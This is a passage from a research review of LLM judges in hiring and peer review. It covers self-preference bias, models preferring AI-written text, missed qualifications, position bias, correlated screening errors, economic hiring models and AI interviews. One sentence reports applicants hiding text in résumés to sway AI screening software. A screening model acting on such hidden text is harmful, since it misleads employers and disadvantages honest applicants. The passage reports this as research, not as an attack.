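Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a serious flaw in it in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right. If so, when it has to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one, it will guess, and pick its own about half the time. This looks like favouritism if the model is compared with a perfect judge, which would never pick the wrong answer.

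Their control swaps the judge's wrong answer for a third model's wrong answer to the same problem. Call the judge *J*, the third model *K*, and the model with the better answer *R*. Let *s*(*J*, *R*) be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over *R*'s, and *s*(*K*, *R*) the probability that it votes for *K*'s answer over *R*'s. Self-preference is then the average, over all problems where *J* and *K* both did worse than *R*, of:

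*s*(*J*, *R*) − *s*(*K*, *R*)

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45 percent of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points, not 50.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference disappeared. (The abstract reads as if 89.6 percent remained, but the conclusion gives the share above the control as 10.4 percent.) The reduction was 99 percent in maths and smaller in tasks with more room for opinion, such as following instructions (79 percent) and truthfulness (68 percent). Some of the larger models kept a clear bias. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still favoured its own wrong maths answers by 20 points, down from 54.

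Summarising news articles is the closest of these tasks to writing a résumé summary. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior news summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. However, another language model labelled which summary was better, so these labels are less certain than the answers to maths problems.

Guessing can't explain the résumé results, though. In the maths example, a judge that guesses looks biased because it picks the wrong answer half the time, when it should never pick it. Xu and colleagues' experiment would count the same judge as unbiased, since it would pick each summary half the time. Guessing would therefore make their estimates of bias smaller, and they still found that GPT-4o would choose its own summary ten times in eleven.

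Xu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o would choose *another* model's summary over the human one. That comparison would help show whether GPT-4o favours its own writing in particular or AI writing in general. Their comparisons between models suggest the latter. With text features held constant, GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and LLaMA 3.3-70B had no clear preference. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries, by 12 percent against GPT-4o and 15.5 percent against LLaMA.

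The evidence that language models share a preference for model-written text is stronger outside hiring. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose products, scientific papers and films from pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. For products, each of the five models chose GPT-4's description 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time. The human texts were not weak, since experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, as Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) note in *Reply to Yu et al*.

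The evidence of bias is weaker for scientific papers. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, found that human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60 percent of the time. The models' preference for these abstracts may therefore have been partly justified, as may GPT-4o's preference for résumé summaries with more facts.

The five models in the final study both wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so the data can also show whether each had an extra liking for its own work. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, split the share of choices that model *j* gave to model *i*'s text into four parts:

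share = baseline + appeal of *i*'s writing + *j*'s general leaning towards AI text + *γ* (only if *i* and *j* are the same model)

The last part, *γ*, was estimated at 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. Żatuchin's result is therefore consistent with a small self-preference, but not with one close to the 41 to 59 points by which the models exceeded people in choosing GPT-4's product descriptions.

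If the same is true of résumés, applicants can use any strong model without knowing which one the employer uses. Those who write their own résumés would be at a disadvantage, including anyone who can't afford a good model or thinks using one is dishonest.

Researchers disagree about what causes the preference. Xu and colleagues favour self-recognition. Models can often distinguish their own text from other text, and those that are better at it show more self-preference. The main alternative is familiarity. Żatuchin reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Familiarity would more easily explain why different models prefer similar text, because the same text should be predictable to models trained on similar data.

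*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that removes writing style. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated every model's picks from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own picks higher ratings. But some models picked better than others, and those got high ratings from nearly every judge. After adjusting for this and for how strict each judge was, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same rating, Chae and colleagues found a remaining self-preference of 0.003 points.

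However, models rated a set of picks about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labelled it as their own than when the prompt labelled it as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Story elements are very different from résumés, but the result suggests a risk for employers who ask applicants which AI tool they used. If the screening model is given the answer, it could start to favour applicants who used the same model.

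### Missing qualifications

A preference for AI-written prose would do less harm if screening models were sensitive to differences in qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this sensitivity in four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They had GPT-5.6 write résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law and medicine. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, producing 210 résumés with a known order of merit.

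The models noticed these changes when they scored résumés from 0 to 100, but did worse when they had to say yes or no. For a software engineering job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé fell from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet the model still shortlisted that résumé every time. When the models had to check qualifications one by one, they reliably found the added ones, but they noticed missing required ones only between 26 percent (MiniMax-M3) and 87 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time.

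This differs from signal collapse because the résumés still contained the information, but the evaluator failed to use it. The two could easily be confused in a test that measured only which candidates passed the screen.

All four models were also more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. Xu and colleagues randomised the order and Laurito and colleagues showed every pair both ways, so these effects don't explain their results. But an employer who runs each comparison only once may be choosing largely by position. Running each comparison in both orders would reveal the problem, but it would double the number of comparisons.

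Scores avoid the ordering problem, but the same score means different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and these cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73. An employer who keeps a cutoff of 60 but switches models could end up interviewing different people from the same applicant pool.

A few applicants try to influence the screening software directly by hiding text in their résumés. An analysis of about 200,000 real résumés found hidden text in roughly 1 percent of them.

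### When every employer rejects the same people

A bad screening decision does much more harm if other employers repeat it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts how Kyle Behm kept being rejected for jobs, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Researchers call it *systemic exclusion* when screening shuts someone out of every job they apply for.

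Employers can reject the same applicants even when they don't all use the same model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a market in which every firm has the same kind of vacancy and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If applicants applied to 20 firms that each chose independently and at random, 0.3 percent would get no interview (0.75 to the power 20). If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and 75 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent still got none.

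Some of those applicants were presumably poor fits, and good screeners should agree about them. Kim and colleagues therefore rated 450 of the résumé and job pairs by hand and measured how far each model's rating was from theirs. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. That is probably an overestimate, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. But the errors were more alike among the more accurate models, which is harder to explain by odd human ratings. If this continues, employers who each buy the best model available will increasingly make the same mistakes.

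Bommasani and colleagues studied an older kind of screening, using data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All of the employers used algorithms from one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The algorithms scored how applicants played a set of online games; they did not read résumés and were not language models. They recommended about 58 percent of applications, and employers typically rejected the rest.

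Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendations, compared with about 3 percent expected if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate. Among those who applied to ten, 4 percent still got none. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies that did not all share one screening system. This suggests that the excess comes from the shared vendor, although the two sets of jobs and applicants also differed in other ways.

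The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

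Applicants to employers that used pymetrics could take its games only once every 330 days, so a poor result carried over to their applications at other employers. An applicant with a chatbot can rewrite a résumé after every rejection. Rewriting should help if the screening models gave the résumé a low score because of its writing, and since the models seem to score writing similarly, a version that does well with one may do well with others. Rewriting won't help an honest applicant if the models all score the same degree or employment gap too low.

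A shared screener also has some advantages. Employers will usually still fill their vacancies, so shared screening affects who gets a job more than how many people do. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. The applicants who got jobs were happiest with them when all the firms used the same model, because the favourites could choose between many offers. The firms did worst in that case because they were less likely to hire the applicants the researchers had rated most highly.

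The same simulation suggests that applicants could have less incentive to apply to many firms if those firms use similar screening models. When firms chose at random, applicants who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who applied to one. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely, because each extra application got the same result as the last.

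## Proposed hiring rules when applicants can polish anything cheaply

If anyone can polish an application, an employer must decide how much weight written material still deserves. Qian and Yu work out the best rule for an employer who fills a fixed share of places from a large pool of applicants.

The employer can see each applicant's *observable quality*, a single number that sums up credentials and work history. It can't see their *latent quality*, *x*, which covers everything else that matters for the job. The applicant sends a *report*, *r*, about *x*. This could be a cover letter, a take-home assignment or anything else they prepare for the employer. Reporting one's true quality or less is free, but exaggerating costs

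*c*((*r* − *x*)₊ / *θ*)

The small plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, and *c* is a function that rises more and more steeply. The last term, *θ*, is manipulation ability, and a higher *θ* makes the same exaggeration easier. As in strategic classification, the employer announces its rule first and applicants respond to it.

Suppose that *c*(*u*) = *u*² and the job is worth 1 to every applicant. Each applicant will exaggerate until the cost reaches 1, which happens when the report is *θ* points above the truth. Someone with *x* = 8 and *θ* = 1 will report up to 9, while someone with *x* = 5 and *θ* = 5 will report up to 10. An employer who sets the bar at 9.5 therefore hires only the worse applicant. If both had *θ* = 1, the worse applicant would stop at 6, and a bar of 8.5 would admit only the better one.

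### Unequal polish is worse than universal polish

In this example, the difference in *θ* between the two applicants misleads the employer. Suppose *θ* is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 11 for both strong applicants (*x* = 8) and weak ones (*x* = 5). Then 40 percent of strong applicants and 10 percent of weak ones pass a bar of 15, so passing is good evidence of quality. If *θ* instead ranges from 1 to 101 and the employer raises the bar to 60, the pass rates are 49 percent for strong applicants and 46 percent for weak ones.

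A better tool for everyone would do less damage. If *θ* were between 100 and 101 for all applicants, a bar of 108 would let in every strong applicant and no weak ones.

Qian and Yu prove that no cleverer rule avoids the problem, even one that can hire some applicants by lottery. As *θ* varies more among people with the same credentials, the rule with the highest welfare approaches hiring on credentials and work history alone. They call this *strategic feature collapse*.

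This can happen even if applications don't look alike. Galdin and Silbert found that proposal scores were more spread out after ChatGPT's release, which fits the model if much of that wider spread reflects who used a writing tool.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that *θ* is independent of latent quality among applicants with the same credentials. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. The assumption is less plausible for a programming job that involves using AI all day. If *θ* were always ten times *x*, strong applicants could report up to 88 and weak ones only up to 55, so a bar of 70 would separate them however widely *θ* varied.

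Weaker applicants often seem to gain more from AI, as the weakest writers did in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Suppose *θ* is 4 for the strong applicant and 7 for the weak one. Both can then report up to 12, so no bar admits only the strong one, even though *θ* varies very little. A lottery could still separate them. If a report of 9.5 earned a 25 percent chance of the job, it would cost the strong applicant 0.14 and the weak one 0.41, so only the strong applicant would find that chance worthwhile.

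Qian and Yu acknowledge this evidence but point out that it doesn't test their assumption directly. A weak writer may be just as good at the job as a strong writer with the same credentials.

The model also treats credentials as fixed. If employers put more weight on degrees and job titles, applicants have more reason to collect them, and in Spence's model that can waste resources too.

### A second route for applicants with weak credentials

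Strategic feature collapse is complete only in the limit. When *θ* ranges from 1 to 101, an employer can still select only strong applicants by setting the bar at 108. A strong applicant then needs a *θ* of at least 100 to pass, which only 1 percent have, and no weak applicant can pass.

Qian and Yu's *dual-track* rule uses this. Applicants whose credentials are above a cutoff are hired without sending a report. Some applicants below the cutoff can still be hired if they send a report that meets a very high standard, which the employer adjusts to their credentials. The employer also raises the cutoff slightly to keep the total number of hires the same.

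When *θ* is widely spread, no other rule does noticeably better than the dual-track rule, but its gain over hiring on credentials alone can be tiny. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, the employer hires half the pool, and hiring on credentials alone yields 1.375 in value per applicant. Under the same assumptions, an employer who could see latent quality would get about 1.76. Once the spread in *θ* grows tenfold, the dual-track rule improves on credentials alone by only about 0.001.

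The employer also has to know the highest *θ* in each group. If a new model raised the maximum from 101 to 104, some weak applicants could also clear the bar of 108. An employer would have to keep revising the bar as models improved, and might learn that it was too low only after making bad hires.

People who get in through the second track lose nearly all of the job's value to them in producing their reports. Qian and Yu's measure of welfare counts this loss, but an employer who cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to. Suppose everyone's *θ* is between 100 and 101, and the employer has decided to hire on credentials. If it also requires a report of 100 from the people it is about to hire, they can all produce one, so the same people get the jobs. But an applicant with *x* = 8 and *θ* = 100 loses 85 percent of the job's value by producing the report.

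Qian and Yu prove that this waste can approach the full value of the jobs to the people hired. The employer would neither gain nor lose by dropping the requirement, so a pointless one could stay in place for years.

Writing a cover letter with a chatbot takes too little time to be wasteful on this scale, and the time applicants save is one reason Galdin and Silbert's simulated loss of surplus was so small. The risk of waste is greater with take-home assignments, because an employer can respond to better submissions by setting longer assignments.

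### Giving everyone the same rewrite

If unequal polish is the problem, an employer could polish every résumé itself. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer run each submitted résumé through its own language model, score both versions and keep the higher score.

They first had eight models improve 50 résumés from people qualified for a job and 50 from people in another occupation. For a product manager job, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised the unqualified résumés to about the level of qualified ones that no model had edited. Cheaper models helped much less. Rewriting a résumé a second time changed little, so the employer's rewrite should mainly help applicants who haven't already used a good model.

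Suppose a qualified applicant with a good model has a 60 percent chance of passing the screen, and one with a poor model has a 20 percent chance. The employer also screens its own rewrite of each application, which passes half the time whether or not the original does. If an applicant needs only one version to pass, the first applicant's chance rises to 80 percent and the second's to 60 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

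The employer's rewrite also gives unqualified applicants another chance. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only if the old cutoff still keeps all of them out, which is certain when the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use. They also prove that repeating the rewrite many times would eventually remove the effect of unequal access, but only if the employer's model is at least as good as the applicants' best. An employer could be sure of meeting both conditions only with a model exactly as good as the applicants' best.

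The test of the scheme used 520 résumés from the technology sector and software that scores résumés by how closely their words match the job advert. Half the applicants had GPT-4o and the rest had no model.

| Job | Qualified applicants who passed | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | 11 percent, rising to 14 | 10 points, falling to 5 |
| Designer | 22 percent, rising to 38 | 27 points, falling to 1 |

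When the second group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small and the scheme made little difference.

In Qian and Yu's terms, the employer's rewrite narrows the spread in *θ* that causes strategic feature collapse. It might also offset screening models' preference for AI-written text, because every résumé would have an AI-written version. But it can't add evidence that the original résumé lacked. Even with the second version, 86 percent of qualified project managers didn't pass, because the employer had set the cutoff high to keep out unqualified people.

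### Cheap tests and harder tests

Another option is to collect new evidence. In *Can Labor Markets Function in the Age of AI?*, Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy (2026) model a firm that sees each applicant's experience and a noisy application, then decides whether to pay for a full evaluation. In this model AI makes applications noisier, whereas in Qian and Yu's model applicants choose how much to exaggerate. According to a summary in Chinese by 冷眸 (2026), *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*, the firm responds to the added noise by relying more on experience, and may end up evaluating only experienced applicants or nobody. The proposed remedy is a cheap assessment before the full evaluation.

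Suppose a full interview costs $500 and reliably identifies good matches. A good match is worth $2,000 to the firm and $1,000 to the applicant, and 20 percent of inexperienced applicants are good matches. Interviewing one of them brings the firm $400 on average, which is less than the interview costs, so the firm interviews none. Counting the applicant's gain too would raise the interview's average value to $600, more than its cost. Now suppose a $20 test passes 90 percent of good matches and 20 percent of other applicants. If the firm tests all the inexperienced applicants and interviews those who pass, it makes about $170 per applicant after paying for the tests and interviews.

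This works only if applicants can't have AI take the test for them. If chatbots helped more than about 63 percent of the poor matches pass, the firm would lose money on the test and go back to ignoring inexperienced applicants.

Some large employers in Mexico already use a cheap test. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied a hiring platform whose WhatsApp chatbot asks people how far they agree with 42 statements about their behaviour at work. A separate model for each firm uses the answers to predict whether an applicant would stay longer than 90 days, without information about work history. When comparing a worker who stayed with one who left, the models at three firms each ranked the one who stayed higher at least 85 percent of the time. No firm's model did better than chance at the other two, so these models, unlike the shared screeners in the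 previous section, needn't all reject the same people.

But the 85 percent comes from workers the firms hired without using the test. Once the answers affect who gets a job, applicants have a reason to claim that they always follow instructions, and they can work out which answer the employer wants without a chatbot.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, look at harder tests, such as coding assignments. They distinguish two kinds of effort. Mechanistic effort applies known rules, and AI makes it much more productive. Creative effort improves the result more when the person has expertise. The employer sees only the overall result. Once AI is good enough, an extra hour of mechanistic work improves that result more than an extra hour of creative work, even for experts, so nobody makes any creative effort and the test no longer separates experts from others. Qiu and colleagues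 conclude that employers should set tasks in which enough of the result depends on creative work.

Qiu and colleagues looked for creative and mechanistic effort in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Stronger contestants used at least 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. These results support the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but they don't show whether tests fail once AI is good enough, because the competitions took place before ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues also report that Google is piloting interviews in which candidates use AI assistants to fix a broken codebase, and interviewers assess how well the candidates direct the assistants and check their output.

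The weak point of testing applicants on creative work is the assumption that such work will keep depending on human expertise. Pal and Park (2026) note in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* that AI can now make progress on long-standing problems in several fields of mathematics. A task that needs an expert this year may not next year, so employers would have to keep redesigning their tests.

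Pal and Park model academic hiring, where committees see a list of papers and the result of an interview that tests understanding. Applicants can study their field deeply or use AI to produce papers with little understanding. Suppose committees hire only people who have many papers and pass the interview. If a job is worth 10 to a very able applicant and the extra effort of studying deeply reduces that value by 4, deep study is worthwhile only when the interview catches at least 40 percent of those who used AI instead.

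Even an accurate interview may change nothing. If a long list of papers is enough to make someone worth hiring, committees will hire applicants who have one whatever the interview shows, and applicants have no reason to study deeply. If papers alone aren't enough, the model can still reach a self-fulfilling outcome in which committees assume that every applicant skipped deep study and hire nobody, so nobody studies deeply.

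### Interviews led by AI

Most of these proposals have little or no field evidence, but AI-led interviews have been tested in a large randomised trial. For that trial, Jabarian and Henkel (2026, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment firm that used an AI voice agent to interview applicants. The trial covered 48 job postings, all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

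*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that 67,056 eligible applications were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups. In every group, human recruiters made the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer. They were also more likely to start the job and to stay in it, and those hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the increase in offers to the AI collecting better information. Its interviews were more consistent across applicants while still adapting to what each person said, and the transcripts contained more that was relevant to hiring. More lenient recruiters could also have made more offers, but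 that should have reduced retention or productivity.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical problems disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them as human-led ones. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer.

The trial compares two kinds of interviewer, so it doesn't show how much employers can learn from an interview that they can no longer learn from a letter. Interviews may also be less informative for jobs such as accounting than for customer service, where most of the work is talking to strangers.

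The trial also did not vary whether applicants had help with their answers. An applicant at home could have a chatbot listen to the questions and suggest replies. If that became common, a spoken answer would be another report that some people can polish more easily than others. An employer could supervise the interview in person, though that would be less convenient, or allow AI openly, as Google's pilot does.

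Letting applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer might produce a signal that is harder to polish. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Reshidi, who argue that the choice is informative because applicants pick the method they expect to do better under. It would be less informative if most people chose the AI because it was easier to schedule.

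Employers or job sites could also charge applicants a small fee to show interest. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes field experiments in online labour markets, including one where workers could move their application to the top of the list. Such signals helped connect workers with employers, and the matches held up over time. A chatbot can't lower the fee, but a fee is a more direct sign of how much someone wants the job than of how well they would do it, and it is a bigger burden for poorer applicants.

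### Who loses when credentials count for more

In Qian and Yu's model, hiring on credentials excludes some people who would do the job well but have weak credentials, in favor of people with strong credentials who would do it worse. Ashlagi and colleagues similarly find that inexperienced applicants who would be good matches are especially disadvantaged. Experienced applicants can still point to their work history, and those who are poor matches may even benefit, because a noisier application is less likely to reveal the poor match.

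New workers also did worse without informative cover letters in Galdin and Silbert's simulation of Freelancer.com. A longer-term worry is that if firms hire only people already trained by other firms, there will be fewer entry-level jobs where people can learn. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because the people it trains can leave.

Credentials may not regain their importance everywhere. In the Upwork fields most exposed to AI, Siddiq and Zhang found that hiring came to depend less on workers' profiles and more on price. Where AI does much of the work, beginners may find it easier to get hired than to get paid well.

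AI-led interviews may also help people with less experience and fewer credentials. *Better Together* (2025) reports that these interviews favoured such people in an experiment that randomised 37,000 applicants.

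## Conferences where AI helps write both the papers and the reviews

An employer who no longer trusts cover letters can test or interview applicants. A scientific conference has fewer such options, because it has to judge the paper itself. AI conferences publish much of the field's leading work and choose papers by peer review. Authors submit a complete paper, and the organisers send it to three or four reviewers, many of whom have their own papers under review at the same conference. Each reviewer writes a report and gives a score. The authors reply, the reviewers may change their scores, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends whether to accept the paper. The programme chairs make the final decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions,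 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, and accepted about 27 percent of the papers.

Luck played a large part in peer review even before chatbots. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had two independent committees judge some of the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, *Review Arcade*, 2026). So when a model disagrees with a human reviewer about a paper, the model isn't necessarily wrong.

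### The growth in submissions

Much of the evidence on AI in peer review comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews and scores. Its submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Knight (2026) that submissions grew by 25 percent a year before ChatGPT and 59 percent a year afterwards. ICLR 2027 has 40,458 papers in review, 115 percent more than the year before, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026).

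Chatbots probably explain part of this growth, but it was already picking up before ChatGPT came out. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that submissions rose by 56 percent in 2019 and 65 percent in 2020, then by only about 15 percent in each of the next two years. They rose by 45 percent for ICLR 2023, and authors submitted those papers before ChatGPT's release.

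In *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the AI task force of *Organization Science*, a management journal, compared two periods of almost two years each and found that submissions rose by 42 percent. The first period ran until November 2023, so it included ChatGPT's first year. The task force ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text a model wrote. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, and those with more of it made up all of the increase. This doesn't prove that chatbots caused the whole increase, because researchers who would have submitted anyway also move from the first group to the second when they start writing with a chatbot.

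Pressure to publish seems to matter too. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing far more in them. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to *Organization Science* rose more from those schools than from others with similar earlier records, and most of the extra papers contained AI writing.

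Wang and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI makes individual scientists write more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before review. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper that a detector flagged, and estimated that output then rose by 36 to 60 percent, depending on the preprint site. Renault and colleagues (2026) objected that this method can show an increase where none exists. If a detector flagged one paper in ten at random, an author who posted one paper in a year would have a 10 percent chance of being counted as an AI user, while an author who posted six would have a 47 percent chance. Authors therefore tend to enter the AI-user group just as their output is rising. In simulations where AI had no effect, Renault and colleagues found increases similar to the published ones. AI may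 still have raised output, but this method can't show that it did.

### Models in official roles

Some conferences have officially brought models into reviewing while leaving scores and decisions to people. At ICLR 2025, the model only suggested improvements to reviews that people had written, and reviewers could ignore them. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ran this as a randomised trial. Wang and colleagues report that 18,946 of 44,831 reviews received feedback, and that reviewers revised 5,031 of those, or about 27 percent. Evaluators who didn't know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative, and the feedback also led to more engagement during the discussion with authors. The random assignment makes this good evidence that feedback changes how people review, but it is weaker evidence about whether the conference chose better papers.

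The AAAI-26 conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave a model a larger role. All 22,977 papers that entered full review in 2025 received a review labelled as AI-written, alongside at least two from people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assessed each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. The system could run code to check results and search the web for related work, and it critiqued its own draft before writing the final version. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The reviews contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, but senior committee members could consult them when deciding which papers should advance.

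Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues, by 0.38 points, and for making technical errors, by 0.22. Of all respondents, 54 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. Among committee members, 47 percent said the AI review had found a problem that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

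The survey was voluntary, and about 2,000 of its 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, so they cover at most 9 percent of those reviews. More fundamentally, an author can find a review thorough and helpful even if its criticisms are wrong. Hatzel and colleagues point out that such surveys can't show whether a model reaches the same judgments as human reviewers, and that high ratings may partly reflect how uneven human reviews are. Every paper in the pilot got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected decisions.

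Biswas and colleagues tested accuracy separately by having a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The AAAI-26 system caught 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a review written from a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76 percent) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45 percent). This test counts only the errors a review finds, so a review that criticised everything would score very well. Survey respondents' complaint about minor issues suggests this is a real concern.

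Conferences also have reason to be careful about asking models for scores. Hatzel and colleagues compared model scores with human ones for 984 papers from a reviewing system for language research. Across five prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed the average human score by 0.76 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 2.5 for every paper would have missed by only 0.68. But the human scores weren't a reliable standard, since the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.26.

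### Reviewers who use models on their own

Many reviewers began using AI without waiting for an official system. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, screened all 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers at ICLR 2026. It classed 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. The papers showed less AI use, and only 9 percent had more than half AI content, as Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports.

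Workload is a likely reason. Reviewers had two weeks to review an average of five papers each, a load that one programme chair called "much higher than what has been done in the past." ICLR's organisers acknowledged complaints about AI-generated papers and poor AI-generated reviews in a statement (ICLR, 2025).

Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from alarming results, but false alarms on purely human text probably explain little of the 21 percent, because a similar test labelled nearly all reviews from the 2022 conference as human-written. It is harder to tell what reviewers used the model for. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and a model had only polished them. A high share of AI text therefore doesn't show that models made the judgments.

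Earlier estimates are lower. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share of AI-modified text in a whole set of reviews without classifying each one. Their estimates for several conferences after ChatGPT's release ranged from 6.5 to 16.9 percent. On test mixtures they made themselves, the method's estimates were slightly too high, at 3.6 percent for a set with no AI text and 12.1 percent for a set with 10 percent. An estimate for a whole conference can't show whether AI-assisted reviews help particular papers get accepted.

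Russo Latona and colleagues used the detector GPTZero to label individual reviews for ICLR 2024. It flagged 17 percent of them, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the years before ChatGPT, when almost every flag must have been a mistake. They estimated that having an AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.9 points for papers near the borderline. But AI assistance was not assigned at random. Reviewers who use AI may be more generous or have less time to look for flaws, and they might have given the same scores without it.

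A trial at ICML 2026 comes closest to a direct test. Among papers whose authors accepted some AI use by reviewers, Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly moved 10 percent to a policy that banned it. The rest stayed under a looser policy, which let reviewers use a model to understand the paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. Average scores were almost identical, and reviews under the looser policy were about 7 percent longer.

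This doesn't refute the ICLR 2024 estimate, because the trial compared policies and many reviewers ignored theirs. In a later survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, even though ICML had rejected papers by reviewers it caught doing so. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the looser policy. If the ban therefore prevented AI writing in only 13 of every 100 reviews, and each of those would otherwise have scored half a point higher on ICML's six-point scale, the average score would have moved by less than 0.07 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial is better evidence that a ban like ICML's makes little difference to decisions than that AI use makes no difference to them.

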